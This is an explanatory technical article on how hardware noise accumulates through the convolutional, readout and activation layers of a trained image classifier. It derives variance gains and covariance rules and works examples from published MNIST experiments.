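# How additive noise in a trained convolutional network accumulates through convolution and pooling

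## The trained network, its noise and what has to be predicted

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most often used for image recognition, that turns a grid of numbers into a decision through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers nearly always train these networks on digital computers, which give the same result each time they repeat a sum. Some engineers then want to run the trained network on analogue hardware, which does the arithmetic with voltages, currents or light, because it can use far less energy. However, analogue hardware adds noise, a small random shift in each number it handles that differs each time.

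Before running a trained network on a noisy device, we need to predict how far the noise will move the network's output from the noise-free result and how often it will change the decision. Much of this follows from the network's weights and the strength of the noise, so we can calculate it without the device.

### From pixels to a class

A greyscale digital picture is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the old ones. The unit that computes one number is a neuron, and the number it passes on is its activation. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. Usually it also adds a constant, the bias, and puts the total through an activation function, a fixed curve such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves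 positive ones alone. In symbols,

$$x = f\Big(\sum_j w_j\, y_j + b\Big),$$

where the $y_j$ are the incoming activations, the $w_j$ are the weights, $b$ is the bias and $f$ is the activation function. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the network gets most of its training examples right. After that they stay fixed.

In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weight for every activation of the previous layer. A convolutional layer instead uses a few small grids of weights, called filters. To apply a 3×3 filter to a 28×28 image, the layer multiplies the nine pixels in the top left corner by the nine weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid, the feature map. It then moves the filter one column to the right and repeats the calculation, moving down one row when it reaches the end of a row. The filter fits in 26 positions across and 26 down,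 so the feature map holds 26×26 = 676 activations, all computed with the same nine weights. Each filter produces its own feature map. If a layer receives several feature maps, each filter has one grid of weights per incoming map, and the layer adds the partial sums. In an example from *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, two incoming maps contribute 37 and 19, so the activation is 56.

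Pooling layers shrink the feature maps and have no weights. A 2×2 pooling layer divides each map into blocks of four activations and replaces each block with its average (mean pooling) or its maximum (max pooling). The conventional design, described in *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), applies convolution, an activation function and pooling in sequence, often several times, then flattens the remaining activations into a vector and feeds it to fully connected layers.

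The last fully connected layer, the readout layer, produces one score per class, so ten scores for handwritten digits. Many networks then apply the softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities but keeps their order, so the decision is the class with the highest score. Noise can therefore change all ten scores without changing the decision, as long as the same class still has the highest score.

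### Where the noise comes from

An analogue computer encodes values as physical magnitudes such as voltages or currents (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*). A common electronic design for neural networks is the crossbar, a lattice of wires with a small resistive device at each crossing. The device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) stores a weight, and the voltage on its row represents an activation. By Ohm's law the current through the device is the product of the two, and by Kirchhoff's law the currents that meet in one column add up. The crossbar therefore computes a whole weighted sum at once, without fetching the weights from a separate memory. Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *Beyond Noise* on the BrainScaleS-2 chip, which multiplies with electric charge instead. The weight sets the strength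 of a current, the input sets how long it flows, and the charge that collects is the product.

The physical processes that perform the multiplications also produce noise. Heat makes charge carriers in any conductor move randomly, which produces thermal noise, and carriers cross energy barriers one by one, which produces shot noise. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) traces both to early twentieth-century work. According to *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), thermal noise and flicker noise (which is strongest at low frequencies) give a stored conductance a different value each time the network runs.

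Digital circuits contain the same moving charges, but their signals represent only 0 and 1, and the two levels are so far apart that a small disturbance almost never turns one into the other. Analogue voltages have no such gap between levels, so if a voltage should represent 0.500 but represents 0.503, the next layer computes with 0.503. Semenova (2025), in *Влияние внутреннего шума на точность работы свёрточной нейронной сети*, a Russian-language study of noise in convolutional networks, writes that noise can enter a digital network only with its input, whereas a hardware network has many internal sources of noise.

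Ulmann and colleagues point out that the converters needed to digitise activations after every layer can use more energy and chip area than the analogue computation itself. Their ideal accelerator would digitise only the final output. Noise from an early layer would then pass through all the later ones, so its accumulation has to be calculated.

These devices have systematic errors as well as random noise. Moving a network from software to a crossbar is "not a lossless operation", Ulmann and colleagues write, because the conductances never quite match the intended weights. The resulting error is much the same on every run. Summ and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by comparing 100 random matrix multiplications on the chip with the exact results. For each neuron, they took the average error as the systematic part and the scatter around it as the noise. The scatter was larger for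 many neurons, but for some the systematic error far exceeded it. The variance calculation covers only the scatter, so a device with large systematic errors needs calibration or retraining first, even if its noise is small.

### Variance and its two rules

Run the same image through a noisy device a hundred times, and any one activation takes a hundred slightly different values. Their variance is the average squared distance from their mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the error in the units of the activation itself. Two rules carry most of the calculation. For independent random quantities $X$ and $Y$, and for any constant $c$,

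$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(cX) = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

Adding a constant moves the mean and leaves the variance alone, so a bias adds nothing to the noise of a weighted sum.

If a neuron has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −2, and the noise in each input has variance 0.002, scaling multiplies each variance by the square of its weight. This gives 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005 and 4 × 0.002 = 0.008, so the noise in the neuron's sum has variance 0.0085. Squaring removes the minus sign, and the weight of −2 accounts for nearly all of the total.

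The addition rule fails if the two inputs carry the same random error, for example because they share a power supply. With weights of 0.5 and −2, the error enters the sum 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 times, so the variance is 2.25 × 0.002 = 0.0045. Part of the error cancels because the weights have opposite signs. With weights of 0.5 and +2, the error would enter 2.5 times, for a variance of 0.0125. Shared noise can therefore lower or raise the predicted variance, depending on the weights.

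### Four types of noise

Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks*, write a noisy activation $y$ as

$$y = x\,\big(1 + \sqrt{2D_M}\,\xi_M\big) + \sqrt{2D_A}\,\xi_A,$$

where $x$ is the activation without noise and each $\xi$ is a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn afresh on every run. The constants $D_M$ and $D_A$ are noise intensities. By the scaling rule, a term $\sqrt{2D}\,\xi$ has variance $2D$, and the factor of two is easy to lose when comparing experiments: an intensity of 0.001 means a variance of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.045.

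The term at the end of the formula is additive noise, which has the same size whatever the activation and so affects weak activations proportionally more than strong ones. The term inside the bracket is multiplicative noise, which grows in proportion to the activation. At an intensity of 0.001, additive noise shifts an activation of 0.5 by about 9% and an activation of 5 by about 0.9%, while multiplicative noise shifts both by about 4.5%.

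Noise in a layer can also be uncorrelated, with a separate random value for each neuron, or correlated, with one value shared by all the neurons at a given moment. Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, explain that this difference arises because processes inside a single component disturb only that component, while a fluctuation in supply voltage or temperature disturbs much of the circuit in a similar way. Both kinds can be additive or multiplicative, which makes four types, and a layer may have several at once.

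The classification grew out of measurements that Semenova and colleagues made on each part of an optical network. The camera contributed mostly uncorrelated multiplicative noise, which they attribute to jitter in its clock. The laser lit all the neurons together, so its fluctuations were correlated and multiplicative. The spatial light modulator, a screen that imprints a pattern on the light, added more correlated multiplicative noise than the laser did. Both the modulator and the output detector added uncorrelated additive noise. None of these parts contributed correlated additive noise, but in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) give the example of temperature and voltage variations in an electronic circuit that other researchers had studied. They also describe how one type can turn into another. The thermal noise of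 a resistor is additive, but if the resistor sets the gain of an amplifier, its noise multiplies the signal.

The formula adds the noise after the activation function, at the neuron's output. Noise can also enter before the activation function, at the neuron's input. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) compare the two cases in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*. The difference matters only where the activation function is nonlinear.

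### The example network

Kolesnikov and Semenova tested their formulas on a small network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values scaled to between 0 and 1. The convolutional layer has five 3×3 filters, which makes 45 weights and 5 × 26 × 26 = 3,380 activations. In one version, these activations go straight to the readout layer, which has ten outputs and so 33,800 weights. In the other, a 2×2 pooling layer sits between the two layers and reduces each feature map to 13×13, which leaves 845 activations and 8,450 readout weights. Kolesnikov and Semenova trained the versions separately, so the readout weights differ in value as well as in number.

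The network has one convolution, no nonlinear activation function and no biases. The code in Semenova's companion study for the max-pooling version disables both the activation function and the biases. The activation function is left out because, according to the study, a nonlinear function can strongly affect how noise accumulates.

Without max pooling, every step from the pixels to the ten scores is a weighted sum, and a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single one, so the convolution adds nothing to what the network can do. The two networks without pooling that Kolesnikov and Semenova report classified 92.32% and 92.11% of the test images correctly, while four networks in which Semenova connected the pixels directly to the outputs reached between 92.34% and 92.55%. Mean pooling, itself a weighted sum, gave 92.66%. Max pooling, the only nonlinear step in any version, gave 96.65%.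 The example is therefore a clean test of how weights and pooling pass noise on, but it doesn't test the effects of activation functions or depth.

Kolesnikov and Semenova added noise to the 3,380 activations of the trained network, usually one type at a time and with an intensity of 0.001, and computed the readout exactly. They ran each of the 10,000 test images 100 times and recorded the mean and variance of every output, which gives 100,000 pairs of values for each noise type and network. Accuracy without noise did not predict output variance well. The two networks with accuracies of 92.32% and 92.11% differed by orders of magnitude in output variance under correlated additive noise.

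### The order of the calculation

To predict the noise at the output, the engineer needs the variance of the noise that the hardware adds to each layer's activations, and whether the neurons in that layer share the noise. The engineer also needs the gain of every later stage, which is the factor by which a weighted layer, an activation function or a pooling layer multiplies the variance that reaches it. The variance added at a given layer is multiplied by all the later gains before it reaches the output. Because the noises of different layers are independent, their contributions to the output variance add.

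Suppose each of three successive layers adds noise of variance 0.002, and the second layer has a gain of 0.25 and the third a gain of 3. In the simplest case, where the gains multiply, the first layer's noise reaches the output with variance 0.002 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.0015. The second layer's noise reaches it with variance 0.002 × 3 = 0.006, and the third layer adds its own 0.002. The total variance is 0.0095, a standard deviation of just under 0.1 in each class score.

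To turn that number into an error rate, the engineer also needs each image's margin, the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an image whose top score leads by 5 keeps its class on practically every run, while one whose top score leads by 0.05 will often change class.

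## Carrying noise through a convolution or a fully connected layer

Convolutional and fully connected layers both compute weighted sums, so the same calculation works for both. Suppose a neuron receives $N$ activations $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the hardware has added a random error $\varepsilon_j$ to each of them. The neuron then computes

$$\sum_j w_j\,(y_j+\varepsilon_j) + b = \Big(\sum_j w_j\, y_j + b\Big) + \sum_j w_j\,\varepsilon_j .$$

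The bracket is the noise-free result, and the last sum is the noise. This separation is exact at any noise strength because a weighted sum is linear. With additive noise, the last sum doesn't depend on the activations, so its variance is the same for every image and an engineer can calculate it once from the weights.

### The two gains

If the noise is uncorrelated, the errors $\varepsilon_j$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The scaling rule turns each term's variance into $w_j^2\sigma^2$, and the addition rule sums the terms. If the noise is correlated, every $\varepsilon_j$ is the same number $\varepsilon$, which comes out of the sum as a common factor and leaves $\varepsilon \sum_j w_j$. The two variances are

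$$\text{uncorrelated: } \sigma^2 \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \text{correlated: } \sigma^2 \Big(\sum_j w_j\Big)^2 .$$

The uncorrelated gain and the correlated gain are the factors that multiply $\sigma^2$. For the earlier neuron with weights 0.5 and −2, the gains are 4.25 and 2.25. If a layer has both kinds of noise and the two are independent, their contributions to the variance add.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of weather-forecasting networks, derives the same sum of squares for a convolution. It also notes that Gaussian noise stays Gaussian after a weighted sum, so its variance is enough to describe it.

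Kolesnikov and Semenova write the gains in terms of averages over the weights. If the $N$ weights have mean $\mu$ and mean square $\eta$, their sum is $N\mu$ and the sum of their squares is $N\eta$. The uncorrelated gain is therefore $N\eta$ and the correlated gain is $N^2\mu^2$.

The uncorrelated gain grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the correlated gain grows with the square of that number. But positive and negative weights cancel in $\mu$ and not in $\eta$. The correlated gain is larger when $|\mu|$ exceeds $\sqrt{\eta/N}$. For a neuron with 3,380 inputs and a mean square weight of 1.435, that threshold is about 0.02, while a typical weight is about 1.2 in magnitude, so a slight imbalance between positive and negative weights is enough to make the correlated gain larger.

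### The gains of a trained readout layer

In the example network without pooling, each score has 3,380 incoming weights. Kolesnikov and Semenova computed both gains for every score in their two trained networks without pooling, which are labelled here by test accuracy.

| Score for digit | Mean weight (92.32% network) | Correlated gain | Uncorrelated gain | Mean weight (92.11% network) | Correlated gain | Uncorrelated gain |
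|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.149 | 252,453 | 4,861 | 0.015 | 2,502 | 5,130 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 434,192 | 6,126 | 0.008 | 791 | 6,283 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 60,772 | 2,777 | 0.018 | 3,603 | 2,734 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 8,309 | 5,137 | −0.119 | 161,337 | 5,721 |
| 4 | 0.166 | 316,110 | 3,552 | −0.009 | 950 | 3,767 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 28,737 | 3,899 | −0.028 | 8,847 | 3,899 |
| 6 | 0.298 | 1,010,896 | 6,232 | 0.150 | 258,406 | 6,036 |
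| 7 | 0.059 | 39,026 | 5,558 | −0.093 | 98,897 | 6,350 |
| 8 | 0.144 | 235,408 | 4,440 | −0.047 | 25,394 | 4,919 |
| 9 | 0.092 | 97,085 | 5,924 | −0.124 | 176,742 | 6,896 |
| Average | 0.125 | 248,299 | 4,851 | −0.023 | 73,747 | 5,173 |

At the paper's noise intensity of 0.001, each gain times 0.002 gives the variance of the score. For uncorrelated noise, the average output variance is 9.7 in the 92.32% network and 10.3 in the 92.11% network. For correlated noise, the averages are 497 and 147, or standard deviations of about 22 and 12.

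The predicted variance differs much more from one digit's score to another under correlated noise. In the 92.32% network, it is 17 for digit 3 and 2,022 for digit 6. In the 92.11% network, it ranges from 1.6 for digit 1 to 517 for digit 6. Under uncorrelated noise, the largest variance in either network is about two and a half times the smallest.

Kolesnikov and Semenova found that these predictions agreed well with their simulation for both kinds of additive noise. Under correlated noise, the simulated variances fell on separate levels for different scores, as expected from the gains.

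Each simulated point has some scatter because it comes from 100 runs of one image, and a variance estimated from 100 Gaussian values is typically off by about 14%. The agreement confirms the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show that a real device produces the assumed kind of noise, because the simulated noise followed the formula's assumptions exactly.

The table also shows that averaging over the whole weight matrix predicts noise variance poorly. Computing a single correlated gain from the average of all 33,800 readout weights of the 92.11% network gives a mean weight of −0.023, a gain of about 6,000 and a predicted variance of 12. That variance is far too high for digit 1 and 43 times too low for digit 6. It is also only a twelfth of the true average over the ten scores, because positive and negative row means cancel before squaring. For uncorrelated noise the errors are smaller,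 but the whole-matrix average still overstates the variance of the digit 2 score by 75% to 90%. Computing one gain per score, from that score's own weights, avoids these errors.

The 92.32% and 92.11% networks have almost the same accuracy but differ greatly under correlated noise. The average correlated gain is the sum of the square of the average row sum (a row is the weights into one score) and the spread of the row sums around that average. In the table, these terms are about 179,000 and 69,000 for the 92.32% network, and about 6,000 and 68,000 for the 92.11% network. The spread is nearly the same in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from the first term, which all ten scores share.

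Training barely constrains the shared part of the readout weights, because adding the same constant to every weight raises all ten scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Noise that enters through the shared part also moves all ten scores together, so a large output variance doesn't by itself mean many wrong answers.

### Multiplicative noise in the same layer

Correlated multiplicative noise multiplies the whole layer by one random factor, and if the readout layer has no biases, each score is multiplied by the same factor. A score $s$ then has variance $2D s^2$ whatever the weights are, and at $D = 0.001$ its standard deviation is 4.5% of the score. The simulated variances were close to $2D s^2$ in both networks.

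Uncorrelated multiplicative noise gives the score a variance of $2D\sum_j (w_j x_j)^2$, where $x_j$ are the noise-free activations. With the earlier weights of 0.5 and −2 and activations of 4 and 1, the products are 2 and −2, so the score is zero and correlated multiplicative noise leaves it at zero. Uncorrelated multiplicative noise doesn't cancel, and at $D = 0.001$ it gives the score a variance of 0.002 × (4 + 4) = 0.016.

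Kolesnikov and Semenova call this case hard to predict because the sum depends on each individual activation, and they plotted only an estimate of the lowest variance to expect. But an engineer who can run the trained network in software can record the activations for each image and add up the squared products. The resulting variance differs from image to image, whereas for additive noise one calculation covers every image.

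### The gains of a convolution

A convolutional layer is a weighted layer in which most of the weights are zero, and Semenova writes it out that way. For a 28×28 image and one 3×3 filter, the full matrix connects 784 pixels to 676 activations, and each activation has nine nonzero weights, those of the filter. The two gains are therefore the sum of the nine squared weights and the square of the sum of the nine weights.

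With $C$ incoming feature maps, a $k \times k$ filter has $Ck^2$ weights, so its uncorrelated gain is $Ck^2\eta$. Its correlated gain is $(Ck^2\mu)^2$ if the incoming maps share the same noise.

Both gains of a filter are the same on a 28×28 image as on a 224×224 image. A fully connected layer that takes in the whole feature map has more weights when the image is larger, and its gains are usually larger too. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) tracks noise through image classifiers to guarantee that small changes to an image don't change its class. The method uses the fact that every position of a convolutional feature map has the same noise variance, because the layer applies the same weights everywhere.

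Semenova lists the weights of several filters trained on MNIST. The network with a single 3×3 filter, which classified 92.28% of the test images correctly, learned

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -0.60 & 0.11 & 0.35 \\ 1.24 & 0.55 & -0.33 \\ -1.34 & 0.85 & -0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared weights in the three rows add up to 0.49, 1.95 and 2.54, so the uncorrelated gain is 4.98. The weights add up to −0.14, 1.46 and −0.64, a total of 0.68, so the correlated gain is 0.68² = 0.46. With pixel noise of variance 0.002, each activation has a noise variance of 0.0100 if the noise is uncorrelated and 0.0009 if it is correlated.

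The same calculation for the other filters that Semenova lists gives these gains:

| Convolutional layer | Weights per filter | Uncorrelated gain of each filter | Correlated gain of each filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 filter | 9 | 4.98 | 0.46 |
| One 5×5 filter | 25 | 4.38 | 0.55 |
| Two 3×3 filters | 9 | 1.92 and 1.67 | 0.45 and under 0.01 |
| Five 3×3 filters | 9 | between 0.05 and 0.77 | between 0 and 0.22 |

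The 5×5 filter has almost three times as many weights as the single 3×3 filter, but its uncorrelated gain is smaller because its weights are smaller on average. A larger filter therefore doesn't always pass on more noise. Within the layer of five filters, the largest uncorrelated gain is about 16 times the smallest, so each feature map needs its own variance. A low gain isn't always an advantage, because small weights also shrink the signal.

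Padding is an exception to the rule that every position has the same variance. Many networks surround the image with zeros so that the feature map stays the same size. If the hardware adds no noise to those zeros, the edges get less noise than the middle. In the top left corner, only the four lower right weights of the filter above would multiply real pixels, and the uncorrelated gain there would be 1.16. Semenova's networks don't use padding.

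### Noise that neighbouring positions share

Uncorrelated noise becomes correlated after a convolution. Neighbouring positions in a feature map share input pixels, so an error in a shared pixel enters both activations. For a 3×3 filter, horizontal or vertical neighbours share six of their nine pixels, and diagonal neighbours share four.

The covariance of two random quantities measures how far they move together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. It supplies the term that the addition rule lacks when quantities aren't independent:

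$$\mathrm{Var}(aX+bY) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

For a convolution, take one position and a second position $p$ rows below it and $q$ columns to its right. A pixel that the first position multiplies by $K_{m,n}$, the second multiplies by $K_{m-p,\,n-q}$. Only shared pixels contribute, so

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \sigma^2 \sum_{m,n} K_{m,n}\,K_{m-p,\,n-q},$$

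where the sum covers the entries for which both weights exist. With $p = q = 0$ it becomes the sum of squares again.

The noise covariance between horizontal neighbours comes from multiplying each weight by the one beside it and summing the products. In the trained filter above, the first row gives (−0.60 × 0.11) + (0.11 × 0.35) = −0.03, and the second and third rows give 0.50 and −1.27, so the covariance is −0.79 times the pixel noise variance. The corresponding multiples are −1.94 for vertical neighbours, 0.61 for a position and its neighbour below and to the right, and −0.69 for a position and its neighbour below and to the left. Dividing by the output variance of 4.98 gives correlations of −0.16, −0.39, 0.12 and −0.14. Positions two steps apart still share between one and three input pixels, and positions further apart share none.

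Feature maps also share noise, because all the filters use the same pixels at any one position. The covariance between two maps at that position is the sum of the products of their filters' matching weights. For Semenova's pair of filters, it is −0.60, a correlation of −0.33. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every input, so in general all the outputs covary.

Suppose the next layer adds two vertically neighbouring activations, each with a weight of 1. Ignoring the covariance gives a gain of 4.98 + 4.98 = 9.97. The true gain is 9.97 − 2 × 1.94 = 6.08, so ignoring the covariance overestimates the variance by 64%. If the next layer subtracts one activation from the other, the covariance term changes sign and the true gain is 13.86, so ignoring the covariance underestimates the variance by 28%.

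The error can be much larger when the next layer combines many positions. Each position of this filter's feature map covaries with 24 others, and those covariances sum to −4.52. Adding them to the variance of 4.98 leaves 0.46, the same as the correlated gain. A later neuron that weights every position in a large area equally therefore gets a variance of about 0.46 per position, while a calculation without covariance predicts almost 11 times as much. Pooling layers also combine neighbouring positions, so these covariances affect how much noise pooling removes.

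The covariance does not affect the readout test described above, because Kolesnikov and Semenova added the noise after the convolution, so it was still independent when it reached the readout weights. It matters for noise that enters earlier, such as noise in the pixels or in the first of two convolutions.

### Keeping track of the covariance

The general rule collects all the variances and covariances of a layer in one table, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with the variances on its diagonal. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns the incoming $\Sigma_x$ into

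$$\Sigma_y = W\,\Sigma_x\,W^{\top},$$

where $W^{\top}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, apply this rule to every weighted layer, including convolutions, and add a rule of their own for activation functions.

The method was tested on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with noise in the input images. For each image, 75,000 noisy copies were run through the network, and the variance of each of the ten scores was compared with the prediction. Over 200 repetitions, the average ratio of sampled to predicted variance was between 1.001 and 1.009 for every score. An older method, which replaces the network with a linear approximation, gave average ratios between 1.38 and 1.73. These results support the covariance calculation through several layers of a trained network, which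 is a harder test than a single readout layer.

The drawback is the size of the matrix. The example network's 3,380 convolutional activations need about 11 million entries, which a laptop can hold in memory. But a 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and Zhen and colleagues count 11.3 billion pairs of values for that input alone.

Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, keep only the variances instead of the full covariance matrix, so the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network once. To support this, they report that large regions of the covariance matrix stayed close to zero in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also note that a fully connected layer needs the full matrix.

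Their observation is correct, but it doesn't make the shortcut safe. Most of the matrix is zero because distant positions share no pixels, yet the few nonzero entries near the diagonal can add up to nearly as much as the variance, as in the trained filter above. Their network also had dropout layers, which strengthen the diagonal by adding independent noise at several depths. Hardware that adds noise at every layer would have a similar effect, but a device with one noisy early layer wouldn't.

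*Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) compares keeping only the variances with keeping full covariance matrices in networks with one or two hidden layers. Keeping only the variances did not carry the input's uncertainty correctly to the output, whereas full covariance matrices gave output uncertainty close to the reference values.

As a compromise, Zhen and colleagues treat the positions as independent but first multiply each variance by $1 + r_{\max}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute correlation they allow for. For the two vertical neighbours above, $r_{\max}$ is 0.39 and the inflated gain is 13.86, which is exactly the true value for the difference of the two activations but more than twice the true value for their sum, 6.08. The method gives an upper limit for two positions at a time, though often a pessimistic one.

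When no activation function separates two weighted layers, the engineer can compute the noise gain exactly, without a covariance matrix, by multiplying the two weight matrices together and summing the squares of the combined weights for each output. In the example network without pooling, each score has 784 combined weights, one per pixel, and the sum of their squares is the exact gain for uncorrelated pixel noise. Most networks have an activation function after each convolution, so their layers cannot be merged this way.

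## Carrying noise through an activation function

Let $u$ be a neuron's weighted sum without noise and $\varepsilon$ the random error in that sum, with variance $\sigma^2$. The neuron applies its activation function $f$ to the noisy sum and outputs $f(u+\varepsilon)$. Because $f$ is curved or kinked, the signal and the noise no longer separate exactly, and the amount of noise in the output depends on $u$.

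### The squared-slope rule

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. If the noise is small, we can replace the curve near $u$ with its tangent:

$$f(u+\varepsilon) \approx f(u) + f'(u)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var} \approx \big[f'(u)\big]^2 \sigma^2 .$$

Here $f'(u)$ is the slope of the activation function at the operating point $u$, so the function's gain is $f'(u)^2$.

The sigmoid, $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, $s(1-s)$, is largest at $u=0$, where it equals 1/4, so the noise variance falls to at most 1/16 of its input value. At $u=2$ the slope is 0.105 and the variance gain is 0.011. As with small weights, the signal shrinks too, because the sigmoid multiplies small differences in it by the same slope.

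ReLU has slope 0 for negative sums and 1 for positive ones, so a neuron blocks the noise when its sum is well below zero and passes it on unchanged when its sum is well above zero.

This gain, unlike that of a weighted layer, changes from image to image because each image gives the neuron a different sum. An engineer can run the network in software and record the slopes. In their 2021 work on deep networks, Semenova and colleagues instead averaged the squared slope over a whole layer, using a distribution of weighted sums estimated from the weights and the input data. The covariance of two neurons' noise is multiplied by both of their slopes.

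### ReLU applied to Gaussian noise

The tangent rule is exact for a function made of straight pieces as long as the noise doesn't carry the sum across a kink. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) derives this for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and the same holds for ReLU. When the sum is near zero, the noise often carries it across the kink, so a more careful calculation is needed.

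If the noise is Gaussian, the calculation has an exact answer. Negative sums contribute nothing to the average, so it is enough to integrate over the positive ones, as *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (2018) does step by step. The results are

$$m = u\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{u}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{u}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = (u^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{u}{\sigma}\right) + u\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{u}{\sigma}\right) - m^2,$$

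where $m$ is the mean activation, $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of the given point. Wright and colleagues credit these formulas to Frey and Hinton in 1999. Thiagarajan, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks Through Input Uncertainties*, use them to carry uncertainty through a network layer by layer. The $u^2$ in the variance is easy to miscopy as $u$, which can make the variance negative.

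At $u=0$, $\Phi$ is 0.5 and $\phi$ is 0.399, so the mean is $0.399\,\sigma$ and the variance is $0.5\,\sigma^2 - 0.159\,\sigma^2 = 0.341\,\sigma^2$. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $u$.

| Noise-free sum $u$ | Gain from the tangent rule | Exact gain | Upward shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2\sigma$ | 0 | 0.006 | $0.008\,\sigma$ |
| $-\sigma$ | 0 | 0.07 | $0.08\,\sigma$ |
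| 0 | undefined | 0.34 | $0.40\,\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | 1 | 0.75 | $0.08\,\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 1 | 0.96 | $0.008\,\sigma$ |

Two standard deviations from the kink, the tangent rule's error is at most about 4% of $\sigma^2$, so an engineer needs the exact formulas only for neurons whose sums lie close to zero. Leaky ReLU behaves similarly. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, derive its mean and variance by writing it as the difference of two ReLUs. With a leak of 0.1, this gives a gain of 0.38 and a shift of $0.36\,\sigma$ at $u=0$.

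ReLU also weakens the correlations that a convolution creates. In the trained 3×3 filter described earlier, vertical neighbours had a noise correlation of −0.39. If both sums are zero without noise, the series that Wright and colleagues derive for the covariance gives a correlation of −0.25 after ReLU. The series is infinite, but a few terms are enough. In a test with two ReLU neurons, a noise standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, they found a maximum error of 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four.

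### Why averaging doesn't remove the shift

Without noise, a ReLU neuron with $u=0$ outputs zero. With noise, the function sets negative errors to zero and lets positive ones pass through unchanged, so the output is $0.40\,\sigma$ too high on average. Averaging 100 outputs reduces the random part of the error from $0.58\,\sigma$ to $0.058\,\sigma$ but leaves this shift at $0.40\,\sigma$. Averaging 100 weighted sums before applying the activation function works better, because it reduces the noise in the function's input to $0.1\,\sigma$ and therefore the shift to $0.04\,\sigma$.

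The shift can also grow in the next layer. ReLU always moves the mean upward, so the shifts of many neurons add up if the next layer's weights have the same sign, while independent random errors partly cancel. Suppose 100 neurons each have $u=0$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the next neuron gives each a weight of 0.1. The shifts add up to $4\,\sigma$, but the random error has a standard deviation of $0.58\,\sigma$. If the weights have mixed signs, most of the shift cancels.

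Curved functions shift the mean too. For small noise the shift is about $\tfrac12 f''(u)\,\sigma^2$, where $f''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. For a sigmoid at $u=2$ with $\sigma=0.5$ this is −0.010, against a random error of 0.052. Wright and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the sigmoid's mean,

$$m \approx s\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+0.368\,\sigma^2}}\right),$$

which gives a shift of −0.009 here. The constant 0.368 is a fitted value, and they note that the best fit depends on the range of means and variances.

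### Where the tangent rule fails

The tangent rule requires the curve to be nearly straight over the whole width of the noise. Semenova and colleagues tested this with a sigmoid whose steepest slope, at its midpoint, is $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is an adjustable parameter. They simulated networks of up to 12 layers, with equal weights and uncorrelated additive noise of intensity 0.0001. The tangent rule's first-order prediction agreed with the simulation for $\alpha=2$, where the steepest slope is 1. For $\alpha=3$, where it is 1.5, the prediction differed from the simulation, and the gap widened with depth.

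The gap grows because each layer multiplies the noise variance by a squared slope of 2.25, until the noise is wide enough to reach the flatter parts of the curve. The tangent at the midpoint is steeper than the curve on either side, so it overestimates the variance once the noise reaches those parts. Whether the noise eventually stops growing depends on the network's depth.

To correct the prediction, Semenova and colleagues replaced the tangent with a Taylor series of up to 15th order, which adds terms for the curve's higher derivatives. The error generally fell as they added terms, but it rose at some orders. At the curve's midpoint, accuracy improved only at odd orders, because the even derivatives are zero there.

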